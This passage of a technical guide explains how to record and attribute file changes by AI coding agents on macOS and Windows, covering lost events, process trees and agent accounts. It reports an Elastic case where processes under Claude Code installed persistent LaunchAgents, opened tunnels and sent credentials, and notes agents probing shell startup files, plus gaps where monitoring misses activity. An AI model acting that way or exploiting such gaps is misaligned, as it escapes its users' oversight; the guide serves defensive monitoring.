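A muted event also leaves no gap in the counters, because they count only messages meant for the client. A recorder that uses a long mute list to reduce load can therefore have a very incomplete record with no gaps in its sequence numbers. If the same events had been dropped under load instead, the recorder could have detected the loss from the gaps.

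The functions `es_mute_process_events` and `es_mute_path_events` can mute only some event types, so the recorder loses fewer events than it would by muting them all. For example, it could mute a program's `CLOSE` events and still receive its renames and deletions. For a small project, though, Elliott's first two suggestions, a fast handler and several clients, are better places to start because neither removes anything from the record.

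### A close before its open

In October 2026 the developer who needed file sizes before and after each write also reported on Apple's forum that their program had received the `CLOSE` event before the `OPEN` event. The developer had been trying to follow each file through an open, some writes and a close.

Apple says Endpoint Security delivers messages in the order in which the operations occurred, but this guarantee applies only within one client. A client that subscribes to both fork and exec, for instance, normally receives a new process's fork first. If one client receives `OPEN` events and another receives `CLOSE` events, either message may arrive first.

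The developer's post doesn't mention how many clients the program used, and there are other possible causes. The program may have passed messages to several threads, which finished handling them out of order. Or the close may have belonged to an earlier opening of the same file, perhaps one made by another process or before the client subscribed.

The counters can help narrow down why events are out of order. Within one client, `global_seq_num` should rise by one with each message the handler receives. If the saved events have these numbers out of order, the recorder's own code reordered them. If the numbers are in order but a close still precedes its open, something else caused it.

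A recorder that uses several clients can rebuild the overall order from the `mach_time` in each message. It should hold events for a short time, perhaps a second, before interpreting them. Otherwise it may handle a file's creation before the event for the process the agent had just started.

A recorder shouldn't require a complete sequence of events. If a `CLOSE` event arrives with its `modified` flag set, the file changed, even if the recorder never received the matching open event. Discarding the `CLOSE` event because the open event is missing would leave that change out of the record.

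The log can also contain extra events. According to a reply on Apple's forum, a system call can fail after ES clients have allowed it, and the system can retry a call and produce several events for it. The log may therefore contain two deletions of `old.js`, or one that failed. Checking at the end whether `old.js` still exists resolves most of these cases.

### The last event of a session

Before it stops, the recorder has to empty its queue. The macOS 27 function `es_sync_client` puts a marker in the client's queue and calls the recorder back once the client has processed the messages ahead of the marker. A recorder would use it like this:

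1. Wait until every process in the agent session has exited.
2. Call `es_sync_client` from outside the handler.
3. When the callback arrives, wait until the recorder's own work queue is empty.
4. Save the final sequence numbers and close the record.

The callback can also arrive because the program has destroyed the client, so the recorder has to keep the client alive until then.

This method may still miss a dropped event. Suppose the agent's last action is to delete `notes.txt`, and the kernel drops the `UNLINK` event because the queue is full. The gap becomes visible only when another numbered message arrives, but the agent has exited and nothing more happens in its process tree. The queue empties and the callback arrives, but the counters show no gap.

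In December 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum whether a successful `es_sync_client` call rules out lost events or confirms only that the client has processed the messages that reached its queue. The developer also asked whether ES offers a final sequence number that would reveal a gap without another event. The developer hadn't observed such a loss and was asking what Apple guarantees.

A recorder can cause that other event itself, so that it doesn't depend on the answer. After the agent session ends, it can start a helper program that creates, renames and deletes a temporary file. If the kernel dropped the deletion of `notes.txt`, the helper's events will show a gap in `global_seq_num`, and the helper's deletion event will show that the missing event was an `UNLINK`. If the helper's events don't arrive, the recorder should wait and try again. Apple doesn't describe this method, so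 a developer should test it under heavy load.

The helper should be a separate process because the recorder may have muted its own file events. It's most useful with a descendants client, because a system-wide client keeps receiving events from the rest of the Mac and can soon detect a gap in the global counter even without the helper.

### How much an ETW trace session can hold

An ETW controller has more influence over when events are lost, because it sets the buffer size and the minimum and maximum number of buffers. Windows starts with the minimum and adds more as needed. If every buffer fills before the writer thread has emptied one, ETW discards new events.

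Suppose a trace session has 64 buffers of 64 KB each and an average event takes 150 bytes:

- 64 × 64 KB = 4,194,304 bytes of space
- 4,194,304 ÷ 150 ≈ 28,000 events
- 28,000 ÷ 20,000 events a second = 1.4 seconds

If a build produces 20,000 events a second and the disk stops accepting data for more than 1.4 seconds, the trace session loses events. If the writer thread keeps working but handles only 15,000 events a second, the backlog grows by 5,000 events a second and fills the buffers in about 5.6 seconds. Adding buffers would delay the loss but not prevent it if the build ran long enough.

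The real capacity is somewhat smaller because each processor fills its own buffer, so several buffers are only partly full at any moment. Events with paths can also be much larger than 150 bytes. Windows stores each character of a path in two bytes, so a 120-character path inside `node_modules` takes 240 bytes. At 300 bytes an event, the same buffers would last only 0.7 seconds.

Memory is cheap compared with a missing deletion, so a recorder can afford more. This version of the earlier `logman` command sets the buffer size to 256 KB, with at least 64 buffers and at most 256, for a maximum of 64 MB:

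```bat
logman create trace agent-changes -o C:\Traces\agent.etl ^
  -bs 256 -nb 64 256 -ft 1 -ets
```

The `-ft 1` option sets the flush timer to one second, so ETW passes on even partly full buffers at least that often. This keeps a live consumer up to date during quiet periods and reduces the number of events lost if the PC crashes, but it doesn't add buffer capacity. Stopping the trace session flushes whatever remains.

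A recorder that writes events to a file and decodes them later is less likely to lose any than one that reads them live. A live consumer that hashes each changed file can fall behind, just as a slow ES handler can. ETW can keep unread events in a temporary file, but that file has a limit too. As on macOS, a recorder can protect process events by giving them their own trace session.

### What the lost-event counters show

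While a trace session is running, a program can query its properties with the `ControlTrace` function. Three of the values count losses:

- `EventsLost` is the number of events that ETW could not record.
- `LogBuffersLost` is the number of buffers that ETW could not write to the log file.
- `RealTimeBuffersLost` is the number of buffers that ETW could not deliver to a live consumer.

One lost buffer can matter more than many lost events, because a full 64 KB buffer holds over 400 events of 150 bytes each. Without writing a program, a user can run `logman query agent-changes -ets` to see the number of lost buffers, and `tracerpt` includes the number of lost events in its summary of a trace file.

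These counters are totals for the whole trace session. ETW doesn't number each event, so the events on either side of a loss look consecutive. If `EventsLost` is 312 at the end, all 312 might be reads by the developer's browser, or one might be the agent deleting `server.js`. ES would at least show how many deletions were missing.

A recorder can estimate when events were lost by querying the counters every second. If `EventsLost` was 0 at 10:14:05 and 312 at 10:14:06, the record is doubtful for about that second. ETW can also send a live consumer an `RTLostEvent`, which indicates that events are missing.

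Losing a file-open event can also leave later changes to that file without a path, and losing a process-start event can leave that process's changes without a link to the agent. After any loss, the recorder should list the running processes again and check the project folder against its snapshot.

ETW can also deliver events out of order. Processors write to separate buffers, and the consumer merges the events by timestamp. If the trace session uses the system clock, which advances in steps of several milliseconds, events from two processors can have the same timestamp and appear in the wrong order. The controller can prevent most of these errors by choosing the more precise performance counter as the session's clock.

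NTFS, the standard Windows file system, keeps a change journal that a recorder can use to check the project after losing events. The journal lists file changes in sequence and, according to *Going beneath NTFS* (Fortuna, 2026), typically goes back about 20 days on an active volume. A recorder with administrator rights can note the current position in the journal before the agent starts and read everything after that point when the agent finishes. The journal includes creations, renames, writes and deletions but not the process responsible, so it can serve the same purpose on Windows as FSEvents does on a Mac.

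### When the Sysmon log is full

Sysmon events can disappear after they are recorded, because the Windows event log has a maximum size and, by default, each new event replaces the oldest once the log is full. If the limit is 64 MB and an average event takes 1 KB, the log holds about 65,000 events. If Sysmon records every new file and an agent's install command creates 40,000, it replaces more than half of the log. By the next morning, newer events may have replaced everything from the agent session.

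An administrator can raise the limit, here to 1 GB:

```bat
wevtutil sl Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon/Operational /ms:1073741824
```

Windows can instead save a full log to a separate file and start a new one, which keeps everything until the disk fills up. It can also be set never to overwrite old events, but it then discards new ones when the log is full, so a log that filled up during an agent session would keep only the start of the session.

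Each event in the log has an `EventRecordID`, which rises by one with each new event. A recorder can use it to detect overwriting. If the last event it read was number 82,410 and the oldest one still in the log is 83,001, it missed the 590 events in between. A recorder that copies events to its own file every few seconds should never miss events this way.

A recorder can't use record numbers to find events that Sysmon failed to log, because Windows assigns a number only when an event reaches the log. Sysmon may drop events on a busy PC, even in version 15.2 and later. An error event (255) can mean that Sysmon couldn't keep up, so a recorder should check for it in every agent session.

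### What a record should state about its coverage

Security products already record when they lose data. LimaCharlie's *Platform*, part of the documentation for a commercial monitoring service, describes an event named `DATA_DROPPED`. The monitoring program on a computer sends it if the program was offline for so long that its internal buffer overflowed. The loss then appears in the log with the other events.

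A change record needs a similar statement, even when nothing went wrong. This invented example uses the dropped events from the table of sequence numbers:

```json
{
  "source": "Endpoint Security, descendants client",
  "system": "macOS 27.2",
  "recording": ["2026-12-05T10:13:58Z", "2026-12-05T10:41:20Z"],
  "agent": ["2026-12-05T10:14:01Z", "2026-12-05T10:41:07Z"],
  "event_types": ["fork", "exec", "exit", "create", "write", "close",
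                  "truncate", "rename", "unlink", "clone"],
  "muted": ["file events from the recorder"],
  "lost": [
    { "after": "2026-12-05T10:22:41.118Z",
      "before": "2026-12-05T10:22:41.164Z",
      "write": 8, "unlink": 3 }
  ],
  "final_check": "passed",
  "not_covered": ["writes through mapped memory",
                  "apps started by launchd"]
}
```

The two pairs of times show that recording began before the agent started and continued after it exited. Without them, an empty record could mean either that the agent changed nothing or that the recorder wasn't running. Elliott told the audit product's developer that the sequence numbers and the lifetime of the recorder's own processes are the only useful evidence of missing events.

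The list of event types omits `SETMODE`, so a reader shouldn't conclude that the agent left file permissions unchanged. The `muted` entry should also include anything on macOS's default mute list, which a system service maintains (Maine, 2026, *Apple Internals*). The recorder can read the muted paths with `es_muted_paths_events` instead of relying on its developer's memory.

The `lost` entry narrows the uncertain period to 46 milliseconds. Up to three deletions are missing from the record, but the snapshot may show which files were deleted. `final_check` means that the helper's events arrived at the end and showed no further gap.

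On Windows, the equivalent details are:

| Source | What to save with the record |
|---|---|
| ETW | Providers and keywords, buffer settings, all three loss counters, and the times at which they rose |
| Sysmon | The configuration file, the first and last `EventRecordID`, and any events with ID 4, 16 or 255 |

If the counters show no gap, the recorder should report "no lost events detected" rather than "complete". "Complete" would also imply that nothing happened through mapped memory, in a muted program or in an app outside the process tree, and no counter in any of the four sources can show that.

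## Tying events to one agent session

A system-wide recorder receives file changes from the agent, the developer's editor, the browser and dozens of background services, so it has to separate the agent session's changes from the rest. The process tree is enough to do this in most cases, but not when the agent has a program outside the tree make the change.

### Following the process tree

The method is the same on macOS and Windows:

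1. Find the agent's first process, the root of the tree. This is easiest if the recorder starts the agent itself.
2. Label the root with an ID for the agent session.
3. When a labelled process starts another process, give the new one the same label.
4. Keep the label after the process or its parent exits.
5. When a labelled process changes a file, add the change to that session's record.

In Python, the core of it takes a few lines:

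```python
session_of = {root_key: "session-1"}

def on_process_start(parent_key, child_key):
    if parent_key in session_of:
        session_of[child_key] = session_of[parent_key]

def on_file_change(process_key, change):
    session = session_of.get(process_key)
    if session:
        save(session, process_key, change)
```

The fourth step matters for background programs. Suppose the agent's shell starts a development server and then exits. macOS makes `launchd` the server's new parent. A recorder that looks up a process's parents only when a file changes would reach `launchd` and miss the server's link to the agent. On Windows, the server keeps the ID of its original parent, which may by then belong to an unrelated program.

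A recorder that starts after the agent can list the running processes and build the tree from their current parents, but it will miss any background process whose parent has already exited.

One agent can also start another, for example when Claude Code runs `codex exec`. The inner agent should get its own label and a link to the outer session.

### The join keys on each system

The keys in the Python example can't be plain process IDs, because macOS and Windows both reuse them. This table shows which fields join a file change to a process, and a process to its parent.

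| Source | Process start | Key for one process | Link to the parent | Link from a file change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint Security | Fork event | Audit token | The fork message describes both processes | Audit token |
| ETW | `ProcessStart` | Process ID and creation time | `ParentProcessID` | Process ID in the header, or `ProcessStartKey` |
| Sysmon | Event 1 | `ProcessGuid` | `ParentProcessGuid` | `ProcessGuid` |
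| FSEvents | None | None | None | None |

On macOS, the recorder also has to copy the label to the new audit token at each exec. In ETW, `ParentProcessID` is only a number, so the recorder has to look up which process had that ID when the child started. The recorder can skip both steps when it uses Sysmon's GUIDs.

None of these sources has a field for an agent session, although some have fields with similar names. Endpoint Security's `session_id` identifies a Unix session, which is a group of processes that usually share a terminal window. The `SessionID` in `ProcessStart` identifies a Windows login session. The Unix session can help separate two agents in different windows, but it's only a hint because any program can start a new one.

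### Linking the tree to a transcript

The process tree can show that `node` wrote `app.js`, but not which request led to the write. The agent's transcript contains the request and the tool call, so the recorder has to match the tree to the right transcript.

Docs.rs' *agent-session 0.3.3*, the documentation for an open-source Rust library, shows one way to do this. The library reads transcripts from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and matches each to a running process tree, which it identifies by the root's process ID and start time. It gives each match a confidence value:

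| Evidence for the match | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A trace showed a process in the tree using the transcript file | 0.95 |
| A process in the tree has the transcript open | 0.90 |
| The library matched the same process and transcript earlier | 0.70 |
| The agent and the transcript have the same working folder, and their times are close | 0.55 |

These numbers are constants in the library's code, not measured error rates, but the ranking they give is sensible. The library takes its evidence from Linux, but Endpoint Security and ETW can also supply the first kind, because both report which process writes to a transcript.

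The evidence in the last row is weak when two agents work in one folder. Suppose a developer starts one Claude Code session at 10:00 and another at 10:30. At 10:45, the latest entry is from 10:44 in the first transcript and from 10:45 in the second. The library compares each transcript's latest entry with each process's start time and matches the closest pair first. The first transcript and the second process are closest, at 14 minutes apart, so the library would match each transcript to the wrong process. It makes this mistake only when it has no better evidence, but a recorder that matched by folder and time alone would make it regularly.

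### Linking a process to a tool call

Hooks tie events to a session more directly. A hook is a command that the user sets up to run before or after each tool call. Claude Code passes it the session ID, the tool's name and the tool's input. The hook runs as a descendant of the agent, so the recorder can follow the process tree from the hook up to the root and link the session ID to that tree without guessing.

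To label the processes as well, the recorder can compare the command in the hook's input with the arguments of the next shell the agent starts, which often contain the entire command. If they match, the recorder gives that shell and its descendant processes the tool call's label. If the agent runs the same command twice at once, the text can't distinguish the two runs, so the recorder should mark the link as uncertain.

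When an agent uses its own editing tool, its process writes the file directly, without a shell. The recorder therefore matches the path in the tool's input with the path in the file event.

It's tempting to skip all this and assign each file change to whichever tool call was running at the time. That fails as soon as two commands overlap, as in this invented example:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
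| 10:14:02 | The agent starts `npm install` in the background |
| 10:14:10 | The agent starts `python3 gen.py` |
| 10:14:15 | Process 4190 rewrites `package.json` |
| 10:14:20 | `gen.py` ends |
| 10:14:40 | `npm install` ends |

Both commands were running at 10:14:15, and either could have rewritten `package.json`. A recorder that chose the most recent command would attribute the change to `gen.py`. If process 4190 descends from the shell that ran `npm install`, the process tree correctly links the change to `npm install`. Overlaps like this are common because agents run commands in the background and give tasks to subagents that work in parallel.

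Timestamps are still useful for catching recorder errors, such as when the tree links a file change to a command that had not yet started.

### Shared editors, folders and daemons

An agent built into an editor is harder to follow than one in a terminal, because the agent's commands run under the editor's process alongside the developer's own terminal, the code formatter and the Git integration. If the recorder labelled everything under the editor, it would attribute the developer's work to the agent. It should label only the shells that match a tool call.

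Direct edits by an agent built into an editor are harder to attribute, because the same editor process may save both the agent's changes and the developer's, so the process ID can't distinguish them. The best available evidence that the agent made a change is a tool call for the same path at about the same time, and the record should describe that link as inferred. A developer who needs a reliable record should run a command-line agent instead. It can run in the editor's built-in terminal, as long as the recorder treats the agent, not the editor, as the root of the process tree.

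Some apps also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Windows*, a setup guide for Codex, lists parallel agent threads among the app's features. If one app process serves several threads, its process tree covers several agent sessions, which can be told apart only by their tool calls.

Two agents working in one folder have separate process trees, so it is easy to attribute each write. The resulting file is harder to describe because it may contain work by both. If the first agent rewrites `server.js` and the second then edits it, the record should list the writes in order and not name a single author for the file. Git worktrees, which the Codex app also supports, avoid the problem by giving each agent its own copy of the project folder.

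The tree also misses work by a program that was already running. Gradle, a build tool for Java and Android projects, keeps a daemon running in the background between builds. If the developer built the project at 9:00 and the agent runs `./gradlew build` at 10:00, the agent's process may only send a request to the existing daemon, which writes the output but belongs to the developer's process tree. Language servers, which analyse code for editors and sometimes rewrite it, can cause the same problem.

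The reverse happens when the agent starts the daemon. The daemon then has the agent's label, so the developer's later builds will appear in the agent's record. For Gradle, the simplest fix is to run the agent's builds with `--no-daemon`, so that the process doing the build starts and ends with the command. For other daemons, the recorder can keep a list of known ones and label their changes "possibly requested by the agent".

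### A Mac where the agent's work outlived the session

Elastic's investigation of a developer's Mac in July 2026 shows what the process tree can and cannot establish. Its researchers found the Mac through two searches. One began with a suspicious domain that a process descended from Claude Code had contacted, and the other with alerts about a program set to start automatically.

The Mac had been producing alerts for days. On July 20, Elastic's software flagged VPN and tunnel programs as malicious, though harmless commercial ones are often flagged too. On July 21, a Python script fetched what looked like analytics data, and the command `cat` changed a file where Claude Code keeps notes for later sessions. The agent may just have been updating its notes. On July 22, the number of alerts about programs started by AI tools rose sharply.

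The main activity came on July 23. Sessions that day included options such as `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, which reduce the number of times a person has to approve a tool call. Most of the work ran in `zsh` shells and helper programs below Claude Code:

- A shell requested a login page repeatedly until it responded, then sent a username and password and fetched a summary of spending. The page was at a temporary public address from localhost.run, a free tunnel service.
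- `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, connected a service on the Mac to the internet. Such a program opens an outgoing connection to a tunnel company, which assigns a public address and sends visitors back through the connection. The Mac's firewall therefore doesn't need to accept incoming connections.
- Commands set up and loaded LaunchAgents, which start at login. Their names referred to a server, several tunnels and a watchdog, which ran every 60 seconds.
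- `pgrep`, a command that searches for running processes, looked for related programs.

Elastic's software also flagged a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder. The earliest alert showed ngrok under a `zsh` shell, and later activity showed it under `launchd`.

The telemetry showed that processes descended from Claude Code sent login details to a public tunnel address and opened a tunnel, and that the same agent activity installed LaunchAgents to keep such access running. It did not show why, and Elastic left two explanations open. A developer may have used the agent to publish a dashboard of advertising costs and check that it worked from outside, or someone may have used it to set up lasting access to the machine. The script contained the Russian word for "check", and its repeated requests resembled malware contacting its operator, but a developer testing a web page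 might write the same loop.

Elastic's telemetry also didn't include the arguments of `cloudflared`, so the researchers reconstructed a typical command and couldn't give the port. Elastic built its account from process, file and network events, not from the prompts in the agent's transcript, which would be the obvious place to look for the purpose.

### Work handed to launchd, a service or a scheduled task

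In the first sighting, ngrok ran under `zsh`, so a recorder could trace it to a shell and perhaps to the agent. By the second, `launchd` had started it, and it could no longer be traced that way. One of the LaunchAgents had ngrok in its name, so the agent's setup probably caused the later start, but the process tree alone doesn't show this.

A recorder can often restore the link through the file that registers the program. On a Mac, it works like this:

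1. A labelled process writes a file to `~/Library/LaunchAgents`.
2. The recorder reads the file and saves the item's name and the path and arguments of its program.
3. When `launchd` starts a program with that path and those arguments, the recorder labels it "started by an item from session-1".

This label should differ from the ordinary one because the program may run for months. The agent caused the installation, but a log file the program writes in October isn't part of a session from July. The change record should list the item as still active, and its later changes should go in a separate record. A descendants client can record the installation, but the third step requires a system-wide client.

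Windows has two common equivalents, services and scheduled tasks. The Service Control Manager, `services.exe`, starts services, which are background programs. The Task Scheduler service starts scheduled tasks, which are programs that run at a set time or after an event such as a login. Creating a service requires administrator rights, but ordinary users can usually create scheduled tasks for their own account.

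Registration is harder to follow on Windows because a process outside the agent's tree can write it. If the agent runs `schtasks /create`, the Task Scheduler writes the task's definition to `C:\Windows\System32\Tasks`. The recorder therefore has to link the `schtasks` command line, which is in the agent's tree, to a file written by a process outside it. The same applies to `sc create` and the registry entry for a new service. The recorder can confirm the result in Windows' own logs. Windows records a new service as event 7045 in the System log, and a new scheduled task as event 4698 in the Security log if an administrator has turned on the relevant auditing.

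An agent can hand over work without registering anything. In a separate case, Elastic found that Claude Code had probed `~/.zshenv`, a file that `zsh` reads whenever it starts. A command that an agent adds there will run in every new `zsh` shell, including the developer's. The recorder would log the edit to `.zshenv` but attribute the command's later effects to the developer. Recorders should therefore highlight changes to shell startup files, LaunchAgents, services and scheduled tasks, even when the change is only a few bytes.

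### Cloud-synchronised folders

If a project is in a folder that iCloud Drive, OneDrive or Dropbox synchronises, the sync program also writes to its files. When an agent on the developer's desktop computer edits `server.js`, the sync program on the laptop downloads the new version and writes it there. The laptop's log correctly identifies the sync program as the writer, but identifying the agent requires a record from the desktop computer.

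An agent on the laptop can also cause sync writes by reading files. Sync services may keep only a placeholder on the laptop until a program opens the file. If the agent searches the whole project, the sync program may download hundreds of files and write their contents to disk. The versions in the cloud haven't changed, so a recorder that treated those writes as edits could report hundreds of edits that never happened.

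It's best to list writes by sync programs separately. If a file that was already on the laptop has the same hash before and after the write, the sync program didn't change its content. Keeping the agent's project outside the synchronised folder avoids both problems, and also stops a mistaken deletion from spreading to the developer's other computers.

### WSL 2 and containers

Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL 2) runs a Linux kernel in a virtual machine on a Windows PC. Agents such as Codex can run inside it. They make their system calls to the Linux kernel, so their shells and tools don't appear as Windows processes. OpenAI recommends keeping WSL 2 projects in the Linux home folder, which is faster than working on Windows files through `/mnt/c`.

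That advice leaves Windows with almost nothing to record, because the Linux home folder is inside a virtual disk, which Windows stores as one large file. Docker Desktop and similar programs create the same situation on a Mac, where Linux containers also need a virtual machine. This table shows what the host's own sources should report, given how these systems work:

| Where the agent changes a file | What the host should report |
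|---|---|
| WSL 2, in the Linux home folder | Writes to the virtual disk file |
| WSL 2, under `/mnt/c` | The file's Windows path, with a process that serves files to the virtual machine |
| A container on a Mac, in the container's own files | Writes to the virtual machine's disk file |
| A container on a Mac, in a shared project folder | The file's Mac path, with a process that belongs to the virtual machine |

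In the second and fourth rows, the host can show which project file changed, but not which Linux process changed it. The host process that appears depends on the version and the file-sharing method, so a developer should test this. If two agents work in the same virtual machine, the host may report the same process for both.

The recorder therefore has to run inside the virtual machine, where it can use Linux tracing tools such as eBPF. A recorder on the host can still cover activity that crosses between the virtual machine and the host. For example, a program in WSL 2 can start `powershell.exe`, which runs on Windows and doesn't appear as a normal child in the Linux process tree. An agent on a Mac can also start a container with `docker run`. That command appears in the agent's Mac process tree, but the container's processes don't.

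### Windows agent accounts

Microsoft is developing a different method, in which an agent runs under its own Windows account. The user name in an event would then be enough to tell the agent's work from the developer's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced these accounts with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in apps and works with local files. The apps it uses also run under the agent account.

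The account comes with Agent Workspace, a separate Windows session in which the agent has its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for every user of the PC. The agent can request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents, Downloads and the Desktop. Ana's project in `C:\Users\ana\shop` isn't in any of them, so she would have to share it with the agent separately.

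The agent's account can identify its activity in some cases where the process tree can't. A background process keeps its account after its parent exits, and a scheduled task that the agent creates for itself would normally run under the agent's account. Microsoft (2025) says that administrators can observe agent accounts with their usual event log tools. Sysmon's process events include the user name, and an ETW controller can add the user's security identifier to each event.

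But each agent has one account for all its sessions, so two sessions would look alike. The account also doesn't cover work by the developer's build daemon or a service that runs as SYSTEM. A recorder would still need the process tree.

Agent Workspace entered private preview in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a general release by early December 2026. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for running agents and their code with limited access, reached general release on October 7, 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says Windows will "soon" let Entra, the company's identity service, help distinguish an agent's activity from the user's.

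MXC offers several kinds of isolation, which affect a change record differently. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that session isolation uses a separate account and attributes everything in the container to that account. Process isolation restricts a program but keeps it in the user's environment. In June 2026, session isolation was experimental and needed a preview build of Windows, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's documentation. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) is unclear about whether the October release changed that.

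### What command-line coding agents use

GitHub Copilot CLI uses MXC's process isolation, which Microsoft recommends for coding agents because it's fast. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, as it stood in late November 2026, likewise describes a coding agent as running in the user's own session, and adds that Windows can tag the agent's processes for attribution. A tag that child processes inherited would be very useful to a recorder, but Microsoft doesn't say there whether ETW or Sysmon events would include it.

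A coding agent may still use an agent account indirectly. Windows has a registry of MCP servers, which are programs that give agents extra tools. By default, Windows runs these servers under a separate agent account. If a coding agent uses one of them to move a file, the change will appear under that account and outside the coding agent's process tree.

Codex on Windows can run commands under a separate local account, as David Wiesen of OpenAI describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. The main program, `codex.exe`, runs under the developer's account and starts a second program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, under one of two accounts that Codex creates during setup. `CodexSandboxOffline` is for commands without internet access, and `CodexSandboxOnline` is for commands with it. The runner then starts the command under the same account, with further limits on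 where it can write.

On a PC with this setup, a file event under `CodexSandboxOffline` almost certainly came from a Codex command. The accounts separate Codex from the developer's editor, but all Codex sessions share them, so they can't be used to tell one session from another. Anything `codex.exe` writes directly appears under the developer's account. The recorder must also follow the process tree across the change of account. Windows uses a service to start programs as another user, so the runner's start event may not have `codex.exe` as its parent, and a developer should test whether it does.

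Creating the accounts requires an administrator's approval, which some company laptops block. Codex then falls back to what OpenAI calls "unelevated" mode and runs commands under the developer's own account, so the account doesn't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. The accounts may also become less common. According to Navigara, which summarises changes to software projects, OpenAI's developers were adding MXC support to Codex in September 2026. If Codex uses process isolation, its commands may run under the developer's account again.

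## A worked change record from each source

Ana, a developer, has a project called `shop`. Her coding agent runs `node update.js`, a script that is already in the project. The script does five things:

1. It writes new settings to `config.json.tmp`, then renames that file over `config.json`.
2. It appends 2 KB to `app.log`.
3. It deletes `notes.txt`.
4. It creates 200 files in an existing dependency folder, `node_modules/dates`.
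5. It registers a background job, which runs `node report.js` a minute later and writes `report.txt`.

The script loads the job as a LaunchAgent with `launchctl` on a Mac and creates it as a scheduled task with `schtasks` on Windows.

The session is an example based on the documentation, not a recording. A real trace would also include file reads by `node` and activity from other programs.

### What each source should report

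The table assumes broad recording settings: a system-wide ES client, an FSEvents stream with file-level events for Ana's home folder, an ETW trace with the `0x1ef0` mask plus process events, and Sysmon rules that cover her user folder and the Windows `Tasks` folder. Brackets show the process the events identify. ETW's file events identify it only by process ID, so the recorder has to look up the program.

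| What happens | Endpoint Security | FSEvents | ETW | Sysmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script replaces `config.json` | `CREATE`, `WRITE` and `CLOSE` for `config.json.tmp`, then `RENAME` over `config.json` (`node`) | `ItemCreated`, `ItemModified` and `ItemRenamed` for `config.json.tmp`, `ItemRenamed` for `config.json` (no process) | `CreateNewFile` and `Write` for `config.json.tmp`, then `RenamePath` (`node`) | Event 11 for `config.json.tmp` (`node`) |
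| Script appends to `app.log` | `WRITE`, then `CLOSE` with `modified` set (`node`) | `ItemModified` (no process) | `Write` with a length of 2,048 bytes (`node`) | Nothing |
| Script deletes `notes.txt` | `UNLINK` (`node`) | `ItemRemoved` (no process) | `DeletePath` (`node`) | Event 23 or 26 (`node`) |
| Script creates 200 files | 200 each of `CREATE`, `WRITE` and `CLOSE` (`node`) | Up to 200 events, or a rescan request (no process) | 200 each of `Create`, `CreateNewFile`, `Write` and `Close` (`node`) | Event 11, 200 times (`node`) |
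| Script registers the job | `CREATE` for the LaunchAgent file (`node`), then `BTM_LAUNCH_ITEM_ADD` (`backgroundtaskmanagementd`) | `ItemCreated` for the LaunchAgent file (no process) | Start of `schtasks.exe`, then a new file in `Tasks` (`svchost.exe`) | Event 1 for `schtasks.exe` with its command line, then event 11 (`svchost.exe`) |
| Job writes `report.txt` | `CREATE`, `WRITE`, `CLOSE` (a new `node`) | `ItemCreated`, `ItemModified` (no process) | `CreateNewFile`, `Write` (a new `node`) | Event 11 (a new `node`) |

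The Sysmon log would mislead Ana most, because it names neither `config.json` nor `app.log`.

The Mac's launch-item event identifies the system service that processed the LaunchAgent, not the script that wrote it. When researchers at the security company Cybereason recorded test malware with `eslogger`, they kept only the events from the malware's own program file, which removed the launch-item event. They found it by searching the full recording for the malware's signing identifier.

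The researchers looked in the home folder and confirmed that the malware had also copied itself there, but the malware's only `CREATE` event was for the LaunchAgent file. They hadn't set `eslogger` to record `clone` events, which may be why the copy didn't appear.

The destination type in the Mac's create and rename events is also easy to misread. It can be an existing file or a new path. In a rename event, an existing file means the rename replaced something. In a create event, a successful creation normally has this type, according to Apple's *es_event_create_t*, because the new file exists by the time ES reports it. A new path in a NOTIFY create event means another client denied the creation. A recorder that applied the rename rule to both would list Ana's 200 new files as 200 replacements.

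### From 623 events to 205 entries

Ana doesn't want to read hundreds of events. The recorder can reduce them to a net record, which contains only the difference between the start and the end:

1. Keep the events from processes that carry the session's label.
2. Follow each file through its renames. If an agent renames `cart.js` to `basket.js` and then to `order.js`, the net change is one rename from `cart.js` to `order.js`.
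3. For each remaining path, compare whether a file existed there before the session and whether one exists there afterwards.
4. Save one entry per change, with the process responsible, and mark any part that is an inference.

The third step gives four possible results:

| File before the session | File afterwards | Net entry |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Created |
| Yes | Yes, after a write or replacement | Altered |
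| Yes | No | Deleted |
| No | No | None, because the file was temporary |

The events usually show whether a file existed before. If the first event for a path is a deletion, as with `notes.txt`, the file was already there. The exception is `config.json` in ETW, where the recorder has to check its earlier list of the project's files.

Leaving temporary files out of the net record works well for a compiler's scratch files but can hide a script. If an agent writes `cleanup.js`, runs it and deletes it, the net record contains everything the script did but not the script itself. A recorder should keep an entry for any temporary file that appears as a program or argument in a process event, and keep the raw events for a while in case someone needs to check the net record against them.

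Here is the result for Ana's session. The counts assume one write per file and leave out files that programs only read.

| Net entry | ES events | ETW events | What the recorder infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered `config.json` | 4 | 7 | That the replacement was a save |
| Altered `app.log` | 2 | 3 | Nothing |
| Deleted `notes.txt` | 1 | 3 | Nothing |
| Created 200 files in `node_modules/dates` | 600 | 800 | Nothing |
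| Registered a background job | 7 | 6 | On Windows, that the `schtasks` command caused the new file in `Tasks` |
| Created `report.txt` | 6 | 6 | That the job came from this session |
| No entry: start and exit of `node update.js` | 3 | 2 | |
| Total | 623 | 827 | |

With one entry per file, each source gives 205 entries, 200 for dependency files and five for other files. If the record groups the dependency files on one line, Ana has only six lines to read.

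ETW records more events for the replacement and the deletion because a Windows program has to open a file before it can rename or delete it. The ETW count excludes `OperationEnd` events, which would add about 600.

A descendants client should receive 617 of the 623 ES events. The other six come from the job that `launchd` starts, so `report.txt` would be missing from the record.

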